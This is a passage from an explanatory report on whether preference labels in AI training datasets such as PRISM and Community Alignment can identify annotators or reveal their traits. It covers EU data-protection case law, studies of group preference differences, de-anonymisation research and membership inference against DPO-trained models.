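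Once the link is cut, researchers can no longer check whether an annotator is consistent or train a model on one person's tastes. A publisher that keeps a private copy with the link intact can still do both in-house, but the annotators remain exposed to the publisher and to anyone who breaks into its systems.

If the publisher entirely destroys the link between annotators and their records, annotators also lose the ability to withdraw their data, because nobody can tell which records are theirs. Kirk and colleagues made two promises to PRISM's participants that depend on this link. Participants had 14 days to withdraw, and the team will remove people's records on request within 30 days of verifying who they are.

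A publisher could keep the link until a withdrawal period ends and then destroy it. This would give annotators some time to change their minds, though some may not discover that their answers identify them until years later. Deleting a record from a public dataset also does not delete it from copies that others have made. PRISM's licence allows anyone to copy and republish what participants wrote, and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy called *prism alignment* that includes the user codes and timestamps.

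### Opinions as personal data in European law

In the European Union, an annotator's right to be informed about data, or to have it deleted, depends on whether the law treats the data as personal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This raises two questions about preference labels: whether a choice between two answers relates to the annotator, and whether the law still treats it as personal data once a code has replaced the annotator's name.

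The EU's Court of Justice addressed similar questions in 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments on a decision about compensation. It replaced the names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several commenters complained that the board had not told them about this.

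A lower court had ruled that the data protection authority should have examined the content, purpose or effects of the comments before deciding that they related to their authors. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. According to its press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), a personal opinion expresses a person's thinking and is therefore "necessarily closely linked to that person".

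This reasoning seems to directly cover an annotator's written explanation. It probably covers many preference labels too, but the court was considering written comments rather than one-bit choices. The argument is strongest for a dataset like PRISM, whose participants were told to use their subjective judgement. A company could argue that an annotator who follows detailed instructions is applying the company's standard rather than expressing a personal opinion.

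An earlier judgment makes that argument harder to defend. In Nowak, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are personal data about the candidate, and added that they are also information about the examiner. An annotator who judges a model's answer is in a similar position to the examiner, although no person wrote the answer.

The Court of Justice held in the SRB case that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. They remain personal for an organisation that can match the codes to names, but may not be for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. A company with a list of its annotators would therefore hold personal data, while someone who downloads the coded preference labels might not. That would depend on what else is in the file, since a downloader could much more plausibly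 claim to be unable to identify people from bare labels than from PRISM's profiles and conversations.

The court also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. The board therefore had to tell people that it might pass on their comments, even if Deloitte could never work out who had written them. By the same reasoning, a company should tell its annotators who will receive their labels, even if it plans to remove the names first.

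The judgment interpreted the data protection law for the EU's own institutions, not the GDPR. The two laws define personal data in the same way, so the reasoning should also apply to the GDPR, but no ruling has yet applied it to preference labels.

After the judgment, the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, and would have established that data are not necessarily personal just because they could be used to identify someone. The Commission said it was taking account of the SRB ruling, according to *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the change would significantly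 narrow the concept of personal data.

The member states' governments, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, began opposing the new definition in February 2026. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reported that a September draft left the general definition unchanged but specified that coded data are not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. The draft would have added to the GDPR roughly what the court had already decided.

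The Council of the EU announced its final negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for replacing names with codes. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and the final negotiations cannot begin until it does. For now, the existing definition applies to annotators' data.

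## Whether groups of annotators prefer different answers

An observer can infer a trait from preference labels only if people with that trait choose differently from other people. The earlier calculation used invented rates, and most of the evidence about real groups comes from PRISM. Researchers have done more work on ratings of toxic or offensive comments, but those ratings may not follow the same pattern as preference labels.

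### Regional differences in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by how often participants scored each one above its rivals, then compared the rankings across groups. They used the opening prompts of 6,669 conversations with 1,246 participants. Among participants in the US, Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those from Africa.

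Some of this movement may be due to chance. Rankings from random samples of 100 participants were noisy, with support spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. The regional groups are probably not much larger than 100 people. When models score so closely, a small difference can move one several places.

The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone in the US sample. Non-white participants were less satisfied with a model chosen by 100 white participants than with one chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. This suggests a real difference between the groups' averages. But participants disagreed a great deal overall, and even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of giving a participant's favourite answer among those on screen.

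*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for finding out what people liked about the answers, which a ranking of models does not show. A language model reads each preference pair and suggests written rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the politer answer. The method merges similar rules, tests them against the recorded choices and keeps the ones that match best. A language model then tries to reproduce the choices by following those rules.

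Findeis and colleagues applied the method to two PRISM groups, which they called A and B. They did not name the regions, but Kirk and colleagues' rankings show that A was Africa and B was Asia. The rules for Group A strongly favoured concise answers, while those for Group B often favoured more detailed ones. Each group's rules reproduced its own choices better than the other group's.

These rules are weak evidence about either region. For Group A, the researchers used only 30 pairs, all of which mistral-7b had won. They left out the pairs in which the same people preferred another model, so a rule in favour of concise answers may describe how mistral-7b writes. For Group B, they used 80 pairs, all of which Llama-2-7b had lost. They also tested the rules on the same pairs from which they had derived them. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations can fit the same choices, and that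 someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice.

### Differences in style

Some preferences are so common that they reveal little about the person who holds them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 PRISM participants had scored from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt, so differences in how strictly participants scored did not affect the results. Answers one standard deviation longer than average scored about 5.6 points higher. A one standard deviation increase in lists and headings was associated with a score 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusals or disclaimers with a score 2.1 points lower.

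Participants differed in how much they cared about length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers.

Those participants were very hard to pick out, because half of them had six conversations or fewer. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's tastes twice, using a different random half of their conversations each time. Across the features they measured, the average correlation between the two estimates was 0.02. Their simulations produced similarly low correlations even when the simulated participants had lasting differences of the size found in PRISM. So the tastes may be real, but six conversations are too few to measure them in one person.

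The researchers then tested whether information about a participant helped predict which of two answers that person would score higher. Of their tests, this is the closest to predicting preference labels, although participants gave scores rather than choosing directly.

| Information added to the basic model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (65.8% correct) |
| Demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
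| Importance the participant gave to qualities such as creativity and safety | −0.23 to +0.02, depending on the method |
| Written feedback from the participant's other conversations | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a stronger general model | +1.11 |

Demographic information made the predictions slightly worse, probably because the model learned group patterns that did not hold for new participants. Participants' stated values did not help either.

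This result is better evidence about style than about values. The model represented answers using features such as length, formatting and positive language, none of which directly recorded which side an answer took. If Catholic participants had consistently preferred answers that opposed abortion, the model could have failed to detect this pattern.

Prediction accuracy is also a poor measure of what labels reveal, because a trait can be reflected in people's choices without helping to predict them. Suppose that 70% of one group and 60% of another choose the longer answer. The best prediction for everyone is the longer answer, so knowing a person's group does not improve accuracy. But if members of each group were all alike, an observer trying to infer a person's group from their choices would reach odds of 19 to 1 after about 136 labels on average. Variation within the groups would again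 limit how often the observer could be right.

### Models adapted to one person

If tastes are personal and lasting, a model trained on someone's past choices should please that person more than a model trained on everyone's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting PRISM participants back two years later. The 530 who returned each compared four models without knowing which was which.

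Two of the models had been trained further on PRISM's preference data. One was trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled judgements. The other also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's judgements. A third model received a written description of the participant, and the fourth had no additional training or information.

| Model | Information about the participant | Chosen as best first answer |
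|---|---|---|
| Trained with a personal code | Their own judgements from 2023 | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's judgements | None | 28.5% |
| Original model | None | 22.0% |
| Given a written description | Demographics, with or without a summary of preferences | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the pooled data. The personal code added about three percentage points, which was borderline statistically significant. If this gain is real, the judgements contained a little information specific to each person that still held two years later.

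Some participants rated a model that had a written description of only their demographic details, such as age, gender and employment, and gave it an average of 52 out of 100. Others rated a model whose description also summarized their stated preferences and past conversations, and gave it 59. The model with a personal code scored 65.

The comparison doesn't clearly show that demographics reveal less about a person's tastes than past choices do. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the written descriptions minimal. The models with descriptions also wrote the shortest answers, which explained much of their poor performance. And a relatively small language model may be bad at using a fact such as someone's age.

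The researchers also gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and written self-description, and asked it to predict how they would rank the four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some of that accuracy may have come from preferences that most people share, such as for longer answers, so the 40% figure does not measure how much the personal details helped.

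### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy, mentioned earlier, is easy to commit even when groups do differ. Suppose that 55% of older annotators and 45% of younger ones prefer the more formal of two answers. Someone who assumes that an older annotator prefers the formal answer will be wrong 45% of the time. Orlikowski and colleagues note, for example, that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that this is not true of every white annotator.

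Their 2023 experiment, described earlier, found no significant benefit from demographic information. For women, for instance, the average score was 62.2 without information about gender, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with randomly shuffled groups. (The score, called F1, reflects both how many toxic comments the model finds and how many of its warnings are correct, and here it gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight.)

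A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), explains why demographic information sometimes appears to help. It used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators in the US, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. None of the ratings compared two answers. The researchers trained a language model to predict individual ratings from the text and either the annotator's ID, their demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both.

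When the model had seen other ratings by the same annotators, demographic details improved its predictions, but annotator IDs improved them much more. For annotators who were new to the model, demographic details hardly helped. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model apparently used a rare combination as a substitute for the person's ID, just as an observer can use quasi-identifiers to find someone's record.

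This suggests that ratings may distinguish individuals better than they reveal demographic groups. But a person's ratings may be recognisable partly because of how strictly they score, which matters less when they choose between two answers. Someone who scores both answers ten points lower than other people still prefers the same one. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that learning from a participant's other conversations improved predictions of their scores, but not of which answer they preferred. Publishing scores may therefore expose more about a person than publishing only choices.

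Zhang and Çöltekin dispute the 2023 result in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). They argue that the earlier models considered only one trait at a time and had too few ratings from each annotator to learn from. Their model combined several traits, including education, politics, age, gender and race. Its F1 score for predicting individual hate-speech judgements was 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model that learned each annotator's habits without demographics. For toxicity, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543.

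The improvement is large, but it may not come from group differences. Zhang and Çöltekin tested the model on new texts rather than new annotators, and almost all the annotators in the hate-speech test had also supplied training data. A detailed combination of traits could again have identified individual annotators. The improvement also depended on which software converted the texts into numbers. With two other programs, a model that used only the text scored about 0.70 on hate speech, and adding demographics raised this by only about 0.01. For toxicity, the gain was 0.03 to 0.04.

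### Everyday and contested questions

A trait might affect only a few judgements, but affect them strongly. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for such cases in four datasets of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive comments. They used a statistical method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and allowed for some annotators being stricter than others. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no trait had a clear effect on its own.

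Combinations of annotators' traits and comments' wording did affect ratings. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In another, women appeared to give higher toxicity ratings than men to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. An average over all comments could easily hide such a difference. Maurer and colleagues also found that the patterns varied considerably between datasets. When they randomly divided the annotators of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

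If the same is true of preference labels, a label on a recipe request would reveal little about the annotator's traits, and an observer would learn most from labels on a few sensitive questions. This has not been shown for preference pairs, but PRISM offers some evidence that preferences depend on the topic. The model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly when participants could talk about anything, while claude-2 did the opposite. An observer who ignored the topic could therefore mistake an annotator's interest in controversial topics for a preference for certain answers.

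Comparing people who asked the same question avoids this problem. Kirk and colleagues found a set of prompts asking "Does God exist?", written by seven religious and seven non-religious participants. The participants still preferred different answers, but 14 people are too few to determine how much of the difference was due to religion.

Labels can reveal an annotator's values only if the two answers express different values. A choice between two almost identical answers about immigration, for example, reveals very little. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, language models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, which makes people's preferences harder to learn. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore used a method that deliberately generates dissimilar answers, and found that it made diverse preferences easier to learn.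 The same method should also make an annotator's values easier for an observer to infer.

Community Alignment is also better suited than PRISM to comparing countries. It contains about 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries, and participants wrote some of the prompts themselves, about things that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another international dataset, describes PRISM as heavily Western and lacking in diversity of values. To compare Community Alignment with its own data, *PLURAL* used only the prompts that participants had written, which still left 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil.

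With that much data, even small differences between countries should be detectable, but their cause would be harder to establish. Community Alignment includes conversations in Hindi and Portuguese, so an apparent difference in values might partly reflect how well the models write in each language.

### When there is no settled preference

All of these comparisons depend on people having settled preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt. They looked for cases where a PRISM participant had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

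Forty-four of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt and answer. One participant who had typed "Hello" scored the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected a preference formed on the spot.

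The earlier finding that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts comes from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency did not simply cancel out across annotators.

Neither dataset shows how often people would reverse a choice between two answers. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, which is some evidence of stability. But people whose stated preferences stay the same can still choose inconsistently. Even within a single PRISM-X session, the model a participant scored highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time.

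Unstable choices give annotators some accidental privacy. If one choice in five in the 60/40 example were a coin toss, the groups' rates would move to 58% and 42%, and the observer would need about 57 labels on average instead of 36. If half were coin tosses, the observer would need 147. But nobody knows how often a particular annotator answers at random, so this protection is not guaranteed. It may also be weakest where an annotator needs it most, since someone with a firm belief about abortion will probably choose more consistently on that subject than between replies to "Hello".

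Instability also makes wrong guesses about annotators more likely. An annotator could not easily correct such a mistake, since they might not remember the choice or might have had no reason for it. But an observer probably could not learn much about an annotator from the inconsistency itself. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent they were.

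Efforts to improve the data could remove some of this accidental protection. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators some questions more than once and giving less weight to answers that appear to reflect no real preference. This would help developers learn what people want, but the remaining labels would also be a more reliable guide to the people who gave them. These checks also require developers to record which labels came from the same person.

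## Experiments that work back from labels to people

In most studies of group preferences, researchers start with people who have stated their traits and examine which answers they like. An observer instead starts with the labels and tries to identify the person or infer the trait. The clearest evidence that this can work comes from film ratings, with less from ratings of comments and very little from preference pairs.

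### Film ratings

Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix figures, given earlier, show how often a few ratings fit only one record. To link a record to a name, they needed an outside source, so they used public film ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Their method scores how well each Netflix record fits the known ratings and accepts the best match only if it is good enough. They found the Netflix records of some known IMDb users this way. The other films in those records suggested the users' political preferences and other sensitive information.

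The attack worked because, for the vast majority of subscribers, no other record among the 500,000 was similar. In *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) adds that viewing habits are fairly individual once the 100 most popular films are left out, and that changing the dates or removing some of the data would have made the attack only slightly harder. The principle is the same as with quasi-identifiers, and Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) write in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that it is at least 60 years old.

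*Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) tests whether a publisher can hide which films people rated by replacing each title and description with an embedding. It uses MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The attacker computes embeddings of publicly available titles or descriptions and looks for the closest match. When the hidden text included the title, an attacker with a list of 1,000 titles nearly always ranked the right film first.

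The researchers then removed titles, actors and directors from the hidden text. An attacker who had only titles did badly, but one who had descriptions from another source still ranked the right film around second on average. The attacker could also use these matches to find users from a few of their ratings, and the success rate rose rapidly with the number of known ratings. Preference data would probably have the same weakness if a publisher replaced the prompts with embeddings.

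An attacker can infer a trait without finding a particular person's record. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker collects data from people who have disclosed the trait, trains a classifier on it, and applies the classifier to everyone else. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) used this approach to predict gender from film ratings alone. It needed relatively few users who had stated their gender, and its predictions were right about 80% of the time. How much this improves on guessing depends on the mix of users. If 70% of them were men, guessing "man" every time would be right 70% of the time.

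A company that chooses which films to ask about can learn a user's trait faster. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) modelled each rating as a combination of the user's personal taste, the film's qualities and an adjustment for the user's group. The simpler of its two strategies starts with the films that reveal the most, which are those with the largest gap between the two groups' adjustments. The other uses the answers so far to choose the film most likely to improve the next guess. After ten questions, these methods were 3% to 20% more accurate than the alternatives, depending on the dataset. The recommendations were no worse, so users would have had little reason to be suspicious.

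A company that assigns preference pairs to annotators could choose the pairs in the same way. Film ratings are probably still more revealing than preference labels, partly because Netflix subscribers chose their own films. A rating from one to five stars can also carry more than twice as much information as a choice between two answers. And many people discuss films in public under their own names, but few mention which of two chatbot answers they preferred.

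Film ratings are also easier to exploit because thousands of people rate the same film, so an attacker can learn directly how men and women rate it. Most preference pairs in a dataset like PRISM have only one judge, so the attacker has to work out which pairs are similar before comparing the people who judged them. Any mistake in that step weakens the inference.

Chatbot Arena is closer to the Netflix case in some ways, because visitors write their own prompts and may post the conversations elsewhere. But an observer trying to identify a visitor from those posts would rely mainly on the text, not the vote.

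### Ratings and explanations from annotators

Some annotation research starts with people's ratings and looks for groups. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests two ways of representing each annotator as a list of numbers, with the aim of better predicting that person's labels. In the first, the model learns a separate list for each annotator. In the second, each possible label has its own list, and an annotator is represented by the average of the lists for all the labels they have used.

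One of the datasets Deng and colleagues used contained ratings from 1,481 people, who judged an average of 41 texts each on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The averages formed visible clusters, which the researchers divided into five groups. The most common demographic traits differed between the groups. The researchers did not report similar clusters in the separately learned codes. None of their other datasets with many annotators included demographic details.

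This result is only weak evidence about preference labels. The average depends only on how often a person used each label, so it could separate people who often choose "very negative" from people who rarely do. For preference pairs, the equivalent would be how often someone chose answer 1 over answer 2. If the order of the answers is random, that figure is unrelated to which kind of answer the person likes.

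Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used a model to try to predict annotators' demographics from their survey answers. The survey asked which online forums and social media they used, whether they had seen toxic content, and whether they thought it was a problem. The dataset also contains toxicity ratings of short texts, with 20 ratings from each annotator.

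| Trait | Correct guesses from survey answers | Correct if always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 47% | 9% |
| Gender | 63% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 40% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 31% |
| Education | 57% | 52% |
| LGBT status | 38% | 81% |

Jaggi and colleagues conclude that survey answers predict race and gender substantially better than chance. The result for gender is believable but modest. The 9% baseline for race looks like a mistake, because the most common group can be as small as 9% of annotators only if there are at least 12 groups. If most of the annotators were white, always guessing "white" would have beaten the model. For LGBT status, the model did much worse than guessing the same answer for everyone.

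The survey answers are also not labels. Adding the text being judged slightly lowered the accuracy for every trait, and the table has no test of the ratings alone. The closest result is mentioned briefly in the paper's appendix, where a model learned a code of eight numbers for each annotator, and these codes had little or no power to predict demographics. But the codes were not good at predicting ratings either. Increasing them to 512 numbers reduced the average error in predicted ratings from 1.12 points to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 4.

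Deleting the columns for race and gender from a published dataset may not be enough to protect annotators' privacy if the columns on favourite forums and attitudes to technology remain. PRISM, for example, also includes survey answers about people's experience with language models and how much they value qualities such as creativity. These answers might contain similar clues, although Jaggi and colleagues did not test them.

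An annotator's written explanations can be much more recognisable than their ratings. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* describes an experiment with four annotators who had decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each decision. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the four apart using 250 sentence pairs, then tested it on another 250.

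Explanations of the same sentences resemble each other no matter who writes them, which makes it harder to identify the writer. The researchers therefore converted the sentences into one embedding and the annotator's label and explanation into another, then removed from the second whatever pointed in the same direction as the first. The classifier identified the right person from a single annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Averaging 50 annotations by the same person raised accuracy to 96.4%, because averaging cancels out what is specific to each sentence and keeps the person's habits.

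Those habits include how long the explanations are and how often the annotator writes in the first person, so most of the signal may come from the writing. The annotators also used the labels differently, with one choosing "neutral" more often than the others, but the 96.4% figure does not show how well labels alone would identify an annotator. It is also far easier to pick one person out of four than one out of a thousand.

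The result still matters for datasets such as PRISM and CoVal, whose participants could also write explanations. If a publisher releases two files and gives each annotator a different random code in each, someone might still match the codes by comparing writing habits.

### A shared taste and a personal one

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal tastes in preference pairs. Their method gives each annotator a list of weights, like the linear reward described earlier, but divides it into two parts:

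weights for one person = weights shared by everyone + that person's deviation

Suppose the shared weights are 0.5 for formality and 1 for length, and one annotator's deviations are −1.5 and 0, so that annotator's weights are −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the formal answer was 0.8 higher on formality than the casual one and 0.1 lower on length. The formal answer therefore scores 0.3 points higher than the casual one under the shared weights, which gives it a 57% chance of being chosen, but 0.9 points lower under this annotator's weights, which gives it a 29% chance.

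The real method takes 4,096 numbers for each answer from an existing reward model. It learns a small set of directions in that space (between one and 20, depending on the test) and each person's weights on them. The researchers then set all the personal deviations to zero and check whether this makes predictions of new choices worse. If it does, the deviations contain lasting information about individuals.

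For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 English-speaking annotators with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared weights predicted about 67% of new choices correctly, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Adding the personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, which is less than the 0.19-point spread between runs. Results were similar when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps deviations small, and when they used only people with at least 250 pairs.

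They also learned deviations for 60 annotators who were not in the model's training data. After five pairs, the personal predictions were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the shared ones, because the model was fitted to noise rather than taste. After 50 pairs, they were still half a point less accurate. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as weights fitted to someone else did.

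The method might have found nothing because it was too weak, so the researchers tested it on data in which they had planted personal tastes. They simulated 60 annotators, each of whom liked some qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge answers from the same pool. In this data, a person's own weights predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than another person's weights did. But the method was still poor at telling individuals apart. For about half of the simulated people, the learned tastes matched someone else's planted tastes better than their own.

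The researchers also added artificial preferences to PRISM's real preference pairs by dividing the participants into two groups that wanted opposite things, with 15 pairs per person. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 54% to 83%, and the method matched about 99% of people to the right group. This is close to attribute inference, except that the researchers had invented the groups. Fifteen labels can be enough to identify a person's group when the two groups want opposite things, but no study of PRISM has found real groups that differ so sharply.

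Eldagla and colleagues also examined LoRe, an earlier personalisation method that had reported higher accuracy. They found that its published code stored the chosen answers as ordinary text and the rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%. A similar error could make an attribute-inference attack look successful, for example if records from one country had a different format.

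### Paragraphs or bullet points

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found a personal taste in the Community Alignment dataset. Their method compares the embeddings of the two answers in each pair and reduces the difference to 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature from examples, in words such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimate how strongly each feature affects people's choices and how much that effect varies between annotators.

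Annotators differed far more over whether an answer should be in paragraphs or bullet points than over any other feature. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The standard deviation of annotators' weights on this feature was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature.

They then gave each annotator with at least 100 labels a personal weight on this feature and kept all other weights the same for everyone. After 16 of a person's conversations, this improved predictions of their remaining choices by up to 1.1%. Choosing the questions helped here too, since fewer conversations were enough when the researchers picked those in which the two answers differed most in format.

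| | Movva and colleagues | Eldagla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is personal | One weight, on paragraphs or bullet points | One to 20 weights, on directions found by the model |
| Annotators tested | Those with at least 100 labels | 200 people with at least 50 pairs |
| Measure | AUC | Share of choices predicted correctly |
| Change from personal weights | Up to +1.1% | −0.07 percentage points |

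The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Movva and colleagues had already identified the most divisive feature, so they needed to estimate only one number per person. Eldagla and colleagues usually estimated several numbers from noisy choices, and errors in the useless ones can cancel out the benefit of a useful one. They also tried a single weight, but it could only strengthen, weaken or reverse the shared taste for each person. It could not describe someone who shares the majority's tastes in everything except bullet points.

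The measures differ too. Given one random pair that answer A won and another that A lost, AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives A a higher probability in the pair it won. Suppose a personal weight correctly raises the predicted chance of A from 60% to 75%. The model already predicted A, so its accuracy stays the same, but its AUC may improve.

Neither paper compares the two methods on the same annotators, so it is unclear which explanation matters most. Both results suggest that the personal part of people's choices is small compared with the shared part, as far as these methods can detect. A preference for paragraphs is hardly secret, so it would matter for privacy mainly if it helped to single someone out or indicated a more sensitive trait.

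Movva and colleagues found some evidence that it might. They tested whether the effect of each feature depended on annotators' age, country, education, gender or politics. The preference for paragraphs varied with age, education and gender. Reactions to answers that emphasised environmental sustainability varied with politics and country, and reactions to those that promoted traditional, authority-respecting choices varied with country.

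These differences were statistically significant, but the paper does not report their size. The regressions also have no term for the individual annotator, so a few people with unusual tastes who gave hundreds of labels could make a whole group look different.

The sustainability feature also shows how easily an observer could misread a label. Answers that mentioned sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. An observer might conclude that the annotators were conservative, but 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and found that the topic was usually irrelevant. One user who had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got advice to rent or buy second-hand. That user probably rejected the answer more because they wanted fashion advice than because of their politics.

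### Predicting choices and inferring traits

Choices can reveal information about people even when personal information barely helps to predict those choices. As in the earlier example of longer answers, two groups can choose differently on average even if knowing someone's group doesn't make any single choice easier to predict.

If two equally large groups chose the more detailed answer 72% and 62% of the time, an observer with 225 labels per person, the median in Eldagla and colleagues' Community Alignment sample, could guess a person's group correctly about 95% of the time, provided everyone in a group chose that answer at the same rate. Accuracy would fall to about 68% if personal rates within each group varied by 10 points.

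A trait could also affect only a few choices. Suppose five of an annotator's 225 pairs concern religion, and religious people choose one side 80% of the time and non-religious people 20%. Knowing whether the annotator is religious would raise the accuracy of predicting their choices on those five pairs from 50% to 80%, but overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. An observer who looked only at the five pairs would still guess correctly whether the annotator is religious about 94% of the time, again assuming that group members are alike.

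Eldagla and colleagues' method would struggle to find such a pattern, because it has to learn each person's tastes mainly from that person's own choices. An attacker with a demographic survey has an easier task, because they can combine the choices of hundreds of religious annotators to learn what distinguishes them, and then only have to decide whether a new person's choices fit. Eldagla and colleagues say that their result does not rule out individual preferences that are weaker or take a different form.

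None of the experiments described here predicts an annotator's religion, age, politics or country from preference labels alone. Doing so would be the most direct test of attribute inference, and both PRISM and Community Alignment contain the labels and survey answers needed to run it.

Such a test would have to train on some annotators and predict the traits of others, since a model that had already seen a person's survey answers might just recognise that person. It would also have to separate what the choices reveal from what the text reveals. One way is to train two models on the same conversations and give only one of them the annotators' choices. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the labels. The prompts in Community Alignment that at least ten people judged would allow a cleaner comparison, because the data from people who judged the same prompts and answers differ only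 in their choices.

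## What a trained model reveals about the labels behind it

Anyone can download an open AI model, but few people see the labels used to train it. Someone with only the model must infer them from how training changed the model, which usually requires the model's files, not just chat access.

### Testing whether a pair was in the training data

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng et al., AISTATS 2025) presents PREMIA, a membership inference test for preference data. An observer who already has a prompt, two answers and the recorded choice uses it to infer whether the developer trained on them.

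The observer compares the trained model with a reference model, ideally the version that existed just before preference training. For each answer, the observer computes

ratio = probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model

and then takes the difference:

score = ratio for the chosen answer − ratio for the rejected answer

Suppose training made the chosen answer 1.8 times as likely as before and the rejected answer 0.7 times as likely. The score is the difference, 1.1. For a similar pair that the developer never used, the ratios might be 1.2 and 1.0, which gives a score of 0.2. The observer picks a cut-off and assumes that pairs scoring above it were in the training data.

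Feng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on two datasets, using either DPO or a reward model with PPO. They report their results as AUROC, another name for the AUC described earlier. Here it is the chance that a random training pair gets a higher score than a random pair from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | Film reviews, DPO | Film reviews, PPO |
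|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, the test identified DPO's training pairs very well but did little better than guessing with PPO. For Mistral 7B trained with DPO, the AUROC was 0.80 using the chosen answer alone, 0.76 using the rejected answer alone and 0.93 using the difference between them. It was still 0.86 to 0.88 when the observer replaced the exact reference model with a related model of a different size.

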